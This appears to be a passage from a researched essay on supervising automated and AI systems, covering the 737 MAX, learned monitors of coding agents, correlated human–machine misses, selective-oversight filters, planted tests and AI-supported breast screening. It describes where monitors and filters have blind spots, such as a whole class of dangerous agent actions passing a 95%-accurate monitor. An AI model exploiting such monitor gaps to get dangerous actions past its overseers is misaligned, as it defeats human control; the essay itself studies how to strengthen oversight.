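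On 28 October 2018, a replacement sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX was off by 21 degrees, and MCAS responded by pushing the nose down. Boeing had not told airlines or pilots that MCAS existed, so the crew didn't understand what was happening. A third pilot who happened to be travelling in the cockpit seems to have been crucial to their recovery, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 Max design, certification* (2019). The next day, a different crew flew the same plane with the same faulty sensor. MCAS responded in the same way, and all 189 people on board died.

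The software repeatably did what its designers had specified, but that behaviour was unsafe when the sensor failed. The two crews responded differently, and only one recovered. On the first day, this human variability, helped by an extra person watching, saved the plane.

The investigators listed the design's false assumptions about how pilots would respond among the causes, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *737 Max crash report finds blame* (2019). Bellamy (2019) adds that they also blamed poor reporting by pilots, inadequate training and weak oversight of the plane's certification. An automatic function that is safe only if pilots quickly recognise and counteract its errors still depends on human supervision, even if its designers didn't think of it that way.

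Sensor faults occur more or less at random in individual planes, but every 737 MAX responded to them in the same unsafe way. Code7700's *Case study Lion Air 610* describes how a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, again after a sensor failure activated MCAS, and how 737 MAX flights stopped worldwide within a week. The two crashes revealed a danger in hundreds of aircraft that had flown normally until then.

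This uniformity also makes repair easier. Boeing could change one program and install it on every plane, whereas an airline that discovers a bad habit among its pilots has to retrain each of them, and the training may not last. Boeing said its changes would prevent the conditions in the Lion Air accident "from ever happening again". That promise covers only one known sequence of events and doesn't rule out other errors that every copy of the program might share.

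### Learned monitors

AI monitors, such as the classifier that now checks Claude Code's actions, share some strengths with automatic trips and some weaknesses with people. They don't tire, so their scrutiny doesn't decline over thousands of commands. Developers can rerun them on thousands of test cases, which few human reviewers would tolerate. If developers fix the version and settings, a monitor can also respond in nearly the same way each time it receives the same input.

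But developers train a learned monitor on examples, and they can't prove that it will catch every dangerous action, even under specified conditions. Manheim lists deliberately misleading inputs and unnoticed changes of context among the known ways machine learning fails.

An average score can hide such failures. Suppose a monitor misses 5% of dangerous actions in a test. If those misses are scattered at random, an agent that attempts three dangerous actions has only about a 1 in 8,000 chance of getting all three past the monitor. If the 5% consists of one entire class of action, an agent that attempts three actions of that class will get all three through. The monitor scores 95% in both cases, so developers need to know which actions it missed as well as how many.

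A learned monitor can therefore reduce how often an agent causes harm, but it can't replace an interlock where a miss would be intolerable. For example, withholding the database password from an agent protects the database better than a monitor that usually detects attempts to delete it.

### Checking the enormous theorem

Mathematics offers a clear case of mechanical checking that found errors human reviewers had missed. The classification of finite simple groups lists all the building blocks of finite groups, which are structures that describe symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math announced that it had translated the whole proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step (*Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*, 2026). Its staff directed dozens of AI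 agents, which produced about 43 million lines of code in 24 days.

The formalization exposed many errors in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as misprints, errors in tables or missing conditions, but Axiom counted 34 noteworthy departures from the published record that it had to resolve. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues found a problem in a published argument for it and used a different argument. The classification itself turned out to be true despite the gaps in the published record.

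This arrangement resembles runtime assurance. The AI agents are complex and can make mistakes, but nobody has to trust them, because Lean's kernel, the small core program that checks proofs, rejects any step that doesn't follow. The kernel checks line 43 million as strictly as line 1, which no human referee could do. People still have to confirm that the definitions and the final statement mean what mathematicians intend, because the kernel would accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

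The kernel also has to be sound. In July 2026, Lean (2026) announced that it had repaired a flaw that let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, even a false one. A separate program for checking Lean proofs didn't have this flaw, but it had an unrelated one, which has since been repaired. A single proof would rarely have exploited both flaws by accident, but the person who discovered the kernel's flaw showed that someone who knew about both could write one that did.

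### When two checks miss the same case

A second check is most valuable when it catches what the first one misses. Suppose a person misses 20% of hazards and a machine misses 30%. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%. More generally, if the person misses a share p, the machine misses a share q, and the correlation between their misses is r, the share that both miss is

pq + r√[p(1 − p)q(1 − q)]

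With a correlation of 0.3, this is 0.06 + 0.3 × 0.183, or about 11.5%, nearly twice as many as under independence.

| Correlation | Hazards both miss | Share of the person's misses that the machine also misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 30% |
| 0.1 | 7.8% | 39% |
| 0.3 | 11.5% | 57% |
| 0.5 | 15.2% | 76% |
| 0.76 | 20% | 100% |

In the last row, the machine catches 70% of hazards when tested alone, but it adds no protection because it catches none of the hazards that the person misses.

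*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) uses this kind of calculation to defend imperfect AI. A laboratory safety benchmark had found that AI models didn't exceed 70% accuracy at identifying hazards, and its developers concluded that the models were unsafe to deploy. Radpour replies that what matters is how much safer a laboratory becomes when an AI model checks the work alongside a person. The paper's table of hypothetical cases multiplies the person's miss rate by the model's, which assumes that their misses are independent. The last column below applies a correlation of 0.3 instead.

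| Case | Person alone misses | Both miss, independent | Both miss, correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rested person, weak AI | 20% | 8% | 13.9% |
| Rested person, average AI | 20% | 6% | 11.5% |
| Tired person, average AI | 50% | 15% | 21.9% |

Radpour's main point still holds, because the AI reduces misses in every case. But with an average AI, the benefit falls from 14 percentage points to 8.5 for a rested person and from 35 points to about 28 for a tired person, so the tired person loses a smaller share of the benefit.

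Radpour maintains that when an AI acts as an adviser, its errors remain largely uncorrelated with human lapses of attention, but offers no measurements of this. The claim is plausible for lapses, since a researcher's drowsiness at 3 a.m. shouldn't make a hazard harder for a program to recognise. It is less plausible for hazards that are intrinsically hard to spot. Suppose 80% of hazards are easy and 20% are hard. The person misses 10% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones, while the machine misses 20% and 70%. Overall, the person misses 20% of hazards and the machine misses 30%. If their misses were independent across all hazards, 6% would get past both. But even if their misses are independent within each group, 10% get past both, because both miss more of the hard ones. Ulery and colleagues found a similar overlap between pairs of fingerprint examiners.

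The person may also defer uncritically to the machine, a form of automation bias that Radpour concedes correlates their errors. If the machine misses 30% of hazards, and a person who would normally miss 20% looks less carefully when it gives no warning and misses 40% of the hazards it failed to flag, 12% of all hazards will get past both. Distrusting the machine also lets hazards through. If the misses are independent but the person dismisses half of the machine's correct warnings about hazards they had overlooked, 13% will get through.

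Radpour cites a clinical study in which AI support reduced diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%. That is a substantial improvement, but more than half of the errors remained. If the doctors and the AI had erred independently, and the doctors had accepted every correct suggestion, an AI that was wrong 30% of the time would have reduced the error rate to under 7%. The AI may have been less accurate than that, the doctors may have ignored some of its advice, or both may have tended to err on the same patients. The two error rates alone don't show which explanation is correct.

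The calculation also leaves out false alarms, which Radpour treats as mere friction compared with missed hazards. If a person wrongly stops 5% of harmless actions and a machine independently wrongly stops 10%, together they will stop 14.5%. False alarms at that rate can lead people to weaken a safeguard, as Uber did when it delayed emergency braking to avoid them. Multiplying miss rates also doesn't account for two checks that interfere with each other. At Überlingen, the controller and TCAS both detected the danger, but the planes collided because the two gave conflicting instructions.

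An organisation can measure the correlation by giving the person and the machine the same planted hazards, without letting either see the other's answers. With 200 hazards and the miss rates above, both would miss about 12 of the same hazards if their errors were independent, and about 23 if the correlation were 0.3. A test of this size would usually detect that difference. Repeating the test with the machine's answers visible to the person would show how much the result changes when the person can defer to those answers or dismiss them.

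## The argument for selective oversight, premise by premise

An organisation that worries about tired or inconsistent supervisors can send them fewer cases. Supporters of selective oversight argue that this makes a system safer as well as cheaper to run. Their argument has four premises:

1. A supervisor's reliability falls as the number of cases grows.
2. Automatic mechanisms can handle routine cases predictably.
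3. A filter can find the cases where a person adds most.
4. The person called in will be ready to judge them.

The argument's conclusion is that reviewing selected cases is safer than reviewing everything. This doesn't quite follow from the premises, even if they are true, because it depends on whether selection prevents more mistakes from fatigue than it causes by filtering out dangerous cases. Someone who reviews everything might tire only slightly, for instance, while the filter misses many dangerous cases.

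### How good the filter has to be

Suppose a reviewer who sees every action catches a share r_full of the dangerous ones. Under selective oversight, the filter passes a share f of the dangerous actions to the reviewer, who catches a share r_sel of those. Selective oversight then catches more dangerous actions if

f × r_sel > r_full

or, equivalently, if f is greater than r_full / r_sel. A reviewer who catches 60% of dangers when reviewing everything and 80% when reviewing selected cases needs a filter that passes more than 75% of the dangerous actions. If the reviewer does no better with fewer cases, even a perfect filter only matches full review, and the only gain is the saved labour.

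This condition leaves out false alarms, where selective oversight has an advantage. A person can't wrongly stop a harmless action that they never see.

### A model of a tiring reviewer

Turan's *Oversight Has a Capacity* uses a simple formula for how a reviewer tires. If ℓ is the number of actions reviewed so far, the chance of catching a dangerous one is

r(ℓ) = max[r_min, 1 − s × max(0, ℓ − C)]

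The reviewer catches every danger up to a capacity of C reviews. Each further review lowers the chance of catching a danger by s, until that chance reaches a floor of r_min. Turan sets s at 0.02 and r_min at 0.2.

Suppose a reviewer has a capacity of 50 actions and faces 200 in a day, of which 10 are dangerous and spread evenly through the day. The reviewer's detection rate is 100% up to the 50th action, falls steadily to 20% by the 90th, and stays there for the remaining 110. The average rate over all 200 is 47.8%, so full review catches about 4.8 of the 10 dangerous actions. Now suppose a filter passes only 50 actions to the reviewer, including 9 of the dangerous ones. The reviewer stays within capacity and catches all 9.

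The filter in this example doesn't need to be very accurate. If it sent only 5 of the dangerous actions to the reviewer, selective oversight would still do slightly better than full review. A filter that chose 50 actions at random would do worse, because it would send only 2.5 dangerous ones on average.

Turan ran the model on 125 proposed actions, with a language model as a working filter. The filter scores each action's risk from 0 to 100, and the reviewer gets every action that scores at or above a threshold. The table gives the safest threshold for each capacity.

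| Reviews before tiring | Share of actions sent at the safest threshold | Dangerous actions that got through | Dangerous actions that got through when the reviewer saw everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending the reviewer every action was worse in all cases. But at the safest threshold the reviewer still received about two thirds of the actions, which is not very selective. This is partly because Turan deliberately picked hard cases and labelled 83 of the 125 as needing approval or outright blocking. Ordinary work contains far more harmless actions, so a filter could probably leave out more.

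Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it, and says so in the paper. The result depends heavily on that assumption. In a separate calculation without fatigue, Turan counted a missed catastrophe as 50 times as bad as a false alarm, and the best policy was to send the person almost everything.

Changing the curve in the worked example has a similar effect:

| How the reviewer tires | Caught by reviewing all 200 | Caught by reviewing 50 selected |
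|---|---|---|
| Turan's curve | 4.8 | 9 |
| Turan's curve with a tenth of the loss per review | 8.9 | 9 |
| Turan's curve with a break after every 50 reviews that restores the reviewer fully | 10 | 9 |
| The decline in Fysh's face-matching experiment | 6.0 | 5.9 |

The last row uses data from Fysh's participants, who caught 66% of mismatched faces in the first 50 pairs and 54% in the last 50, and assumes a steady fall between the two. With that decline, a filter that misses one dangerous action in ten does no better than full review. The breast-screening readers in England detected cancers about equally well throughout a batch, so any cancer that a filter missed would be a net loss.

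The row with breaks suggests an alternative to filtering. Mackworth's observers recovered fully after half an hour's rest, so an organisation with enough reviewers could divide the whole load among them so that each gets breaks. In this model that would be safer than filtering, but it takes four times as many reviews. Premise 1 is well supported for people who watch for brief signals, but much less so for people who judge cases one at a time at their own pace. Nobody seems to have measured the curve for people who approve an agent's actions.

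### When danger is rare

Selection might help even a reviewer who never tires, because people miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools among other objects in an artificial baggage-screening task. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

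Filtering makes dangerous actions less rare among those the reviewer sees. In the worked example, their share rises from 5% (10 of 200) to 18% (9 of 50).

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, searchers adopted a much stricter criterion for reporting one, by 1.8 standardised units, but their sensitivity did not reliably change. Small studies tended to report larger shifts, possibly because journals published striking results more readily, so the true shift is probably smaller than 1.8.

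If the criterion causes most of the effect, a filter that makes danger more common should increase false alarms as well as catches. The best evidence from professionals is roughly consistent with this. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to only about 1%. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 inserted cases, half of them with cancer, in one sitting.

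| Setting | Share with cancer | Cancers missed | Healthy cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | About 1% | 30% | 20% |
| Laboratory | 50% | 12% | 27% |

All six readers in the laboratory found seven of the 15 cancers that the clinic had missed. If a reviewer of agent actions changed in the same way, the filter would have to pass only about 80% of the dangerous actions (0.70 / 0.88) to match full review. The number of false alarms would also fall, from 38 among 190 harmless actions to about 11 among 41, despite the looser criterion. But these figures overstate the benefit, because an 18% share of dangerous actions would probably change the reviewer's behaviour less than a 50% share.

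The two settings differed in more than the share of cancers. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, so it is unlikely to explain the extra misses there. But the rates in the table give a sensitivity (d′) of 1.37 in the clinic and 1.79 in the laboratory. Rarity doesn't usually change sensitivity, so something else about the laboratory may have raised it.

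Other studies of professionals have had mixed results. Evans and colleagues report that Gur's group varied the share of diseased cases in a laboratory and found no change in how well radiologists told diseased cases from healthy ones. A later analysis of the same data found a change in confidence ratings consistent with a shift in criterion. Cytologists and airport screeners have shown the effect, but in a study of blood cells that Caruso and colleagues describe, neither experts nor novices changed their criterion significantly when nobody told them whether their answers were right.

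Across all the studies, feedback after each answer made the shift larger. Supervisors rarely get such feedback, so the problem may be smaller at work than in the laboratory. However, a supervisor who approves an agent's actions and hears of no harm may take that as confirmation that the approvals were correct.

A filter also can't make every kind of danger common. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Even if 18% of the actions sent to a reviewer are dangerous, the reviewer may see a particular kind of attack only once a year.

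### Clearing routine cases automatically

An automatic mechanism can block an action or let it through. Blocking known dangers helps under both continuous and selective oversight, so it doesn't justify showing people fewer cases. Selective oversight also needs mechanisms that let actions through without human review, and premise 2 is weaker for these mechanisms. They can let the same dangerous action through every time, and any guarantee holds only under the conditions it assumes.

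Turan's filter illustrates the difficulty. To let no dangerous action through, it had to stop nearly every harmless one too. The test set was hard because it included disguised commands and harmless ones that look alarming, such as deleting a folder of downloaded packages. A stronger language model could safely clear only a few more actions.

Supporters can reply that people who face too many cases already filter them informally. Conklin and colleagues cite a 2023 industry report in which security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, could not act on 67% of them, and said that 83% were false alarms. Staff learn which kinds of alert are usually harmless and stop reading them. These teams can't realistically review every alert carefully. An explicit filter at least applies rules that someone can inspect and test, while an analyst's habits usually leave no record.

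### Sending cases where a person helps

A filter could send human reviewers the riskiest cases or those the AI model is least sure about, but neither rule necessarily finds the cases where a reviewer would improve the results most. If the model is right on 60% of one kind of case and the reviewer on 50%, sending those cases to the reviewer makes the results worse, even though the model is unsure. If the model is right on 90% of another kind and the reviewer on 99%, the reviewer helps, even though the model is fairly confident.

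Learning to defer is a method that trains a filter on this comparison. For each case x, a gate g(x) gives the probability that the AI decides, and otherwise the person does. In the version that Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, describe, training tries to minimise the average of

[1 − g(x)] × (1 if the person is wrong) + g(x) × (1 if the AI is wrong)

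The term for a correct answer is zero, so the gate learns to defer when the person is more likely than the AI to be right. A limit on the person's workload restricts deferral to the cases where it helps most.

Learning this requires people's answers to many cases of each kind, which are hard to collect when danger is rare. The formula also treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, so a safety application would need to weight them differently. And most versions assume the person is equally reliable all day.

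An earlier paper, *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Supervisory Control for Cyber-Physical Networks* (Firouznia, Peng and Hui, 2018), presents a controller that divides jobs between automation and a human supervisor according to a model of the supervisor's mental state. The design relies on the Yerkes-Dodson curve, which has little support as a general law of supervision.

Zhang and colleagues' method, FALCON, also keeps count of how many cases the person has handled. Each deferral tires the person a little, so FALCON has to consider later cases as well as the current one. It learns by trial and error, with rewards for correct answers and penalties for using the person more or less than planned. In the simulations that train it, the person's accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then declines:

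w(ρ) = w_base + (w_peak − w_base) / (1 + exp[k(ρ − m)])

Here ρ is the number of cases handled, w_peak and w_base are the highest and lowest accuracy, k sets how steep the decline is, and m is the point halfway down. With one set of the paper's values and a session of 100 cases, accuracy starts at 90%, rises to nearly 100% after five cases, then falls to 85% after about 38 and 73% after 60.

On four collections of images, including everyday objects and slides of colon tissue, FALCON was more accurate than four earlier methods no matter how the work was split between person and AI. But all the people in these tests were simulated. For the everyday objects, the AI was right 65% of the time, while the simulated people started at 70% to 90% and fell towards 40% to 50% as they tired. Because they went from better than the AI to worse, a method that tracked their workload had a built-in advantage.

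The simulated people also made errors at random, regardless of how hard a case was. The tests are therefore weak evidence of whether FALCON could find the cases where a real person would help. Waiting for a case didn't tire the simulated people, so the tests also don't capture the harm that idle hours do to real supervisors.

A filter that adapts to the supervisor's condition can also send fewer cases when missing one would do the most harm. On the submarines that Conklin and colleagues discuss, the crew is busiest in some of the situations where a computer intrusion would do the most damage. Their design therefore estimates the technician's workload and the submarine's exposure to attack separately. When workload is high, the filter holds back only low-value alerts, and when exposure is high, it sends more. They haven't tested the design, and they don't fully settle what should happen when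 both are high.

### Sending the hard cases to a person

Critics object that a filter picks out complex and ambiguous cases, where people make the most errors. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, for example, participants fixed only 39% of the silent defects in an agent's code. A reviewer who sees only such cases may do worse on average than one who sees everything.

But a lower average doesn't by itself count against selection. Reviewers face the same dangerous cases under full review, mixed in with easy ones, and filtering out the harmless code around a subtle defect doesn't make it harder to find. Selection should be judged by whether reviewers catch that defect more often after seeing fewer other cases.

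The objection is stronger if hard cases tire people faster. Suppose each of the 50 selected actions in the worked example tires the reviewer as much as three ordinary ones. The reviewer would then catch just over 5 of the dangerous actions instead of 9. Full review includes the same hard actions, so it would also catch fewer, just under 4. Selective oversight would still catch more, but its advantage would shrink from about four dangerous actions to just over one.

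Removing routine cases from review can also take away information. A command to rename an account may look harmless unless the reviewer saw what the agent was doing ten steps earlier. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, recommends letting the agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing the reviewer all of its changes together. This gives the reviewer more context than isolated requests do, but it suits only actions that the reviewer can still undo.

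Some cases are also too hard for any available reviewer to judge. A reviewer's approval adds little protection in these cases, so the organisation would do better to block the action or find an expert.

### Dangers the filter never sends

A reviewer can't correct a mistake in a case they never see. In the worked example, the filter clears 150 actions, and one of them is dangerous. If it cleared ten dangerous actions instead, the reviewer's day would look almost the same, or even safer. Developers who retrain the filter on reviewers' decisions could make this worse, because reviewers decide only the cases the filter already sends them.

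The usual reply is to check some of the cleared actions at random. If the reviewer checks 10 of the 150 each day, the chance of finding that day's dangerous action is only 1 in 15, so random audits are a poor way to stop a particular danger, though they are better for estimating how often the filter fails. With one dangerous action in every 150, it takes about 450 audited actions, or 45 days, to have a 95% chance of including at least one. If the auditor recognises only 70% of dangers, it takes about 640 actions to have the same chance of catching one.

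The extra work reduces reliability only slightly. In Turan's model, a reviewer with a capacity of 50 would still average 98% reliability over 60 actions. A fresh colleague could also do the audits later, although they might come too late if the action was irreversible. Conklin and colleagues' design includes both kinds of check. It records every case the machine handled alone, and it regularly requires the technician to review a sample.

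Unlike a list of known dangers, random audits can catch problems nobody thought to look for. But they are poor at catching rare catastrophes. If an agent does something disastrous once in 100,000 actions, an auditor who checks ten a day would need about 82 years to have a 95% chance of seeing an example.

### Planted test cases

Planted cases can test both the filter and the reviewer much sooner, because the organisation knows the right answers. Airport security already uses them. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes software that adds an image of a gun or explosive to the X-ray of a real bag and tells the screener afterwards that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard have to retrain.

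Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in an agent's output and giving reviewers who miss them a break, a change of task or retraining. But a small number of tests gives only a rough estimate of a reviewer's miss rate. If a reviewer misses 4 of 20 planted errors, their true miss rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 44%. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that employers could use such monitoring for surveillance, and that reviewers may start trying to score well on the tests rather than review well.

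Planted cases may also improve detection by making danger seem more common. In Becker and colleagues' first experiment, students searched for a letter T among Ls, and 10% of the displays contained one. When the researchers mixed 50 extra displays containing a T into 250 real ones, the students found more of the real Ts without raising more false alarms.

The benefit didn't extend to other targets. In a second experiment, students looked for both T and O. If all the planted displays contained one letter, the students became no better at finding the other. Eye-tracking in a third experiment showed that students looked first at shapes similar to the letter the researchers planted most often, which may explain this. An organisation that plants the same few attacks might therefore train its reviewers to find those attacks without making them any better at finding new ones.

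Other studies found less benefit. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's group tried seven ways to reduce the prevalence effect, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, though they also raised false alarms. Chen and Howe (2016) add in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* that a burst's effect wears off within a few dozen cases.

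Chen and Howe therefore planted targets throughout the task, which raised the share of displays with a target from 4% to 44%. They compared one searcher working this way with two searchers who independently checked every display, at the same total workload. Neither experiment gave convincing evidence that planting improved sensitivity. In the second experiment, which used artificial tumours, planting raised both hits and false alarms. In the first experiment, searchers took 23 seconds to decide that no target was present, compared with 13.5 seconds under double checking. Planting on this scale would use up much of the time that a filter saves. Using fewer planted tests is easier to justify for measuring reviewers' performance than for improving it.

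### Skill and awareness

An objection to premise 4 dates back to 1983, when the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. As a machine takes over more of the work, its operators lose the skills and awareness they need to step in, but they are still responsible for the cases it can't handle. Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents have the same effect. They cite studies that link long use of AI to weaker critical thinking and lost skills, and interviews in which programmers describe feeling distant from the code they have to review.

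Some of this evidence is preliminary. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who used a language model to write essays, but it didn't measure how well a supervisor catches errors. Their objection is also to the oversight of AI agents in general, and they themselves recommend saving people's attention for decisions that need it. Continuous review may preserve awareness of what the agent is doing, but it probably does little for the skills needed to do the work, because a programmer who approves 200 commands a day isn't practising programming.

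Even so, the loss could cancel the benefit of a filter. In the worked example, selective oversight beats full review only if the reviewer catches more than 53% of the dangerous actions that the filter sends (0.478 / 0.9). A reviewer who no longer understands the code could easily catch fewer than that. Whether selective oversight was still better would then depend on how much the same decline affected full review.

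Mitchell and colleagues suggest that people regularly do the underlying task without AI and rotate between assisted and unassisted work. Practice is a plausible remedy for skills lost when automation removed the chance to use them. But it takes working time, and they offer no trial showing how much practice a supervisor of agents needs. Rotation can relieve boredom and fatigue, but it adds handovers, which may be risky, judging by the air traffic control figures.

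Random audits can also keep the reviewer in practice with ordinary work. They rarely include the unusual emergencies for which skill matters most, so planted cases or simulator exercises would have to provide those. To maintain skill, Conklin and colleagues would also send the technician more cases during quiet periods, when a fixed filter would leave the technician idle.

People regain awareness more easily if the system can wait. Before deleting a database, a coding agent can pause while the reviewer reads the earlier steps, asks a colleague or runs a test, but a car can't wait if its driver must brake within two seconds. Premise 4 is therefore much more plausible for approving actions than for taking over control, provided the reviewer has enough time to catch up and the agent doesn't proceed when nobody answers.

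## Selective oversight in practice

The strongest evidence for selective oversight in real work comes from breast screening in Sweden, where an AI program helped decide how many radiologists would read each scan. Automated cars and coding agents also call on people selectively, but the evidence there is weaker, and the person has a harder time catching up with what the machine has been doing.

### Breast screening in Sweden

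Two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram in Sweden. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which researchers at four sites randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this routine or AI-supported screening between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI-supported group, a program called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 9 or less, and two read the 7.2% that scored 10. The radiologists could see the scores. On scans that scored 8 or more, they could turn on marks around suspicious spots after first reading the scan without them.

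*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the cancers that doctors diagnosed between screenings or within two years of the last one. The table combines the two reports.

| Outcome | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
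| Sensitivity (share of all these cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer who were not recalled) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists therefore found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms.

The result for cancers diagnosed between screenings is less certain. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so chance could explain the difference. Even so, ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents it as a reduction. The researchers set out to show that AI support would not raise the rate by more than 20%, and they narrowly succeeded.

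The higher sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening in the AI group, but the rates imply only about 11 fewer cancers between screenings (roughly 82 compared with 93). If all 76 would otherwise have been diagnosed within two years, fewer than 20 cancers should have appeared between screenings. Most of the extra cancers were probably growing too slowly to appear that soon. Finding them early may still save lives, and Hernström and colleagues report that many were small invasive cancers, with no increase in the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts. But some might never have caused harm. Later screening rounds should help to distinguish these from cancers that were simply found early, which should be missing from the next round.

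### Why the trial doesn't isolate fatigue

The trial can't show that the radiologists in the AI group did better because they had less to read, since the two groups also differed in other ways. Radiologists in the AI group had marks that pointed to suspicious spots, and they knew each scan's risk score before they began. Hernström and colleagues revealed the scores so that readers would be more suspicious of high-risk scans and less inclined to raise false alarms on low-risk ones. In signal detection terms, they wanted readers to adjust their criterion from scan to scan.

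It is also unclear whether the radiologists were less tired. Before each session, they rolled a die to decide which group's scans to read. The AI group needed fewer readings overall, but a session could be just as long in either group. Readers in England detected cancers about equally well throughout a batch, so there may have been little fatigue to relieve.

Other trials suggest that the AI's advice accounts for part of the gain. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review, describes a Korean study in which one radiologist read each scan with or without AI support. Detection was 13.8% higher with support, even though the AI did not reduce the number of readings. In a Swedish study, replacing one of two radiologists with AI produced a 4% gain, and the confidence interval extended down to no gain. The studies used different programs and routines, and the review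 advises against combining their results.

The radiologists also used their own judgment. The program flagged about 1% of scans as extra high risk, and the radiologists were told to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of them. Recalling everyone flagged would have brought back about 400 more women for tests, most of them probably healthy. This willingness to overrule the program is a good sign in specialists, all but two of whom had more than five years' experience of screening.

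The filter in this trial had a less demanding role than the filters in the previous section. Low-scoring scans still went to one radiologist instead of two, who could catch a cancer that the program had underrated. The trial supports using AI to decide which cases need a second opinion, but provides no direct evidence about letting it clear cases that no human sees.

### Cars that ask for help

With conditional automation, the car drives itself on certain roads, and the driver may look away but has to take over when alerted. (With partial automation, such as the systems in the IIHS studies, the driver has to watch all the time.) The car acts as its own filter, which fails if it never alerts the driver. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's own privacy regulator, warns against assuming that automated systems will hand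 over control in unusual situations. A system may not detect that it has reached its limits, and even if it detects that it is uncertain, it won't call for help unless its designers have built in a way to do so. Uber's software at Tempe, for instance, kept changing its classification of what was ahead without alerting the driver until the last moment.

If the car does alert the driver, the driver needs time to respond. Suppose the car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) and alerts the driver seven seconds before it would reach a stopped lorry, when it is 210 metres away. Stopping under hard braking, at 7 metres per second squared, takes about 64 metres. The driver therefore has to start braking within 4.9 seconds, and in that time must look up, understand the situation and choose between braking and steering.

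Experimenters usually measure takeover time from the request until the driver acts. *Take over!* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013) compared warnings of five and seven seconds in a simulator. Drivers with the shorter warning decided sooner but generally responded less well. Takeover time alone is therefore a poor measure of safety, because a fast response can be a bad sign.

Drivers also vary widely in how quickly they take back control. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 people to resume control in a simulator when nothing was wrong. They took between about 2 and 26 seconds, and a second task made their times longer and more variable. Some were probably slow because they had no reason to hurry, so these times would exaggerate the delay in an emergency. But designers have to allow for the slowest drivers, and an average of four or five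 seconds doesn't show how slow they are.

Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) found in *Transition to manual* that drivers taking over from an automated car needed around 35 to 40 seconds before their steering became stable. If the car signals the driver to take over just before a difficult bend, the driver may respond in time but still steer badly.

At Tempe, Uber banned the second task, but the driver did it anyway. Conditional automation can't rely on such a ban, because buyers pay mostly for the freedom to do something else. Designers can make the car warn the driver earlier, but only of problems it can detect in advance, such as the end of a motorway. For other problems, the car needs an automatic last safeguard, such as slowing to a stop, in case the driver doesn't respond. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, normally gives the driver at least ten seconds to respond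 before the car begins such a manoeuvre.

### Permission prompts

A coding agent can wait for an answer, so its user has a much easier job than the driver. In practice, users have not used permission prompts for continuous oversight, even though the prompts ask them to approve each action.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure doesn't prove carelessness, because if only one request in a hundred deserves refusal, a perfectly careful user would approve 99%. Anthropic adds that the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before it starts work, which suggests they read plans more closely. But the two rates aren't directly comparable, since a user may reject a plan merely because they prefer another approach.

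The settings users choose are more revealing. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written rules to approve some shell commands automatically, and these rules were often broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off altogether. These users had built filters that were usually crude, and nobody had tested how many dangerous actions each one let through.

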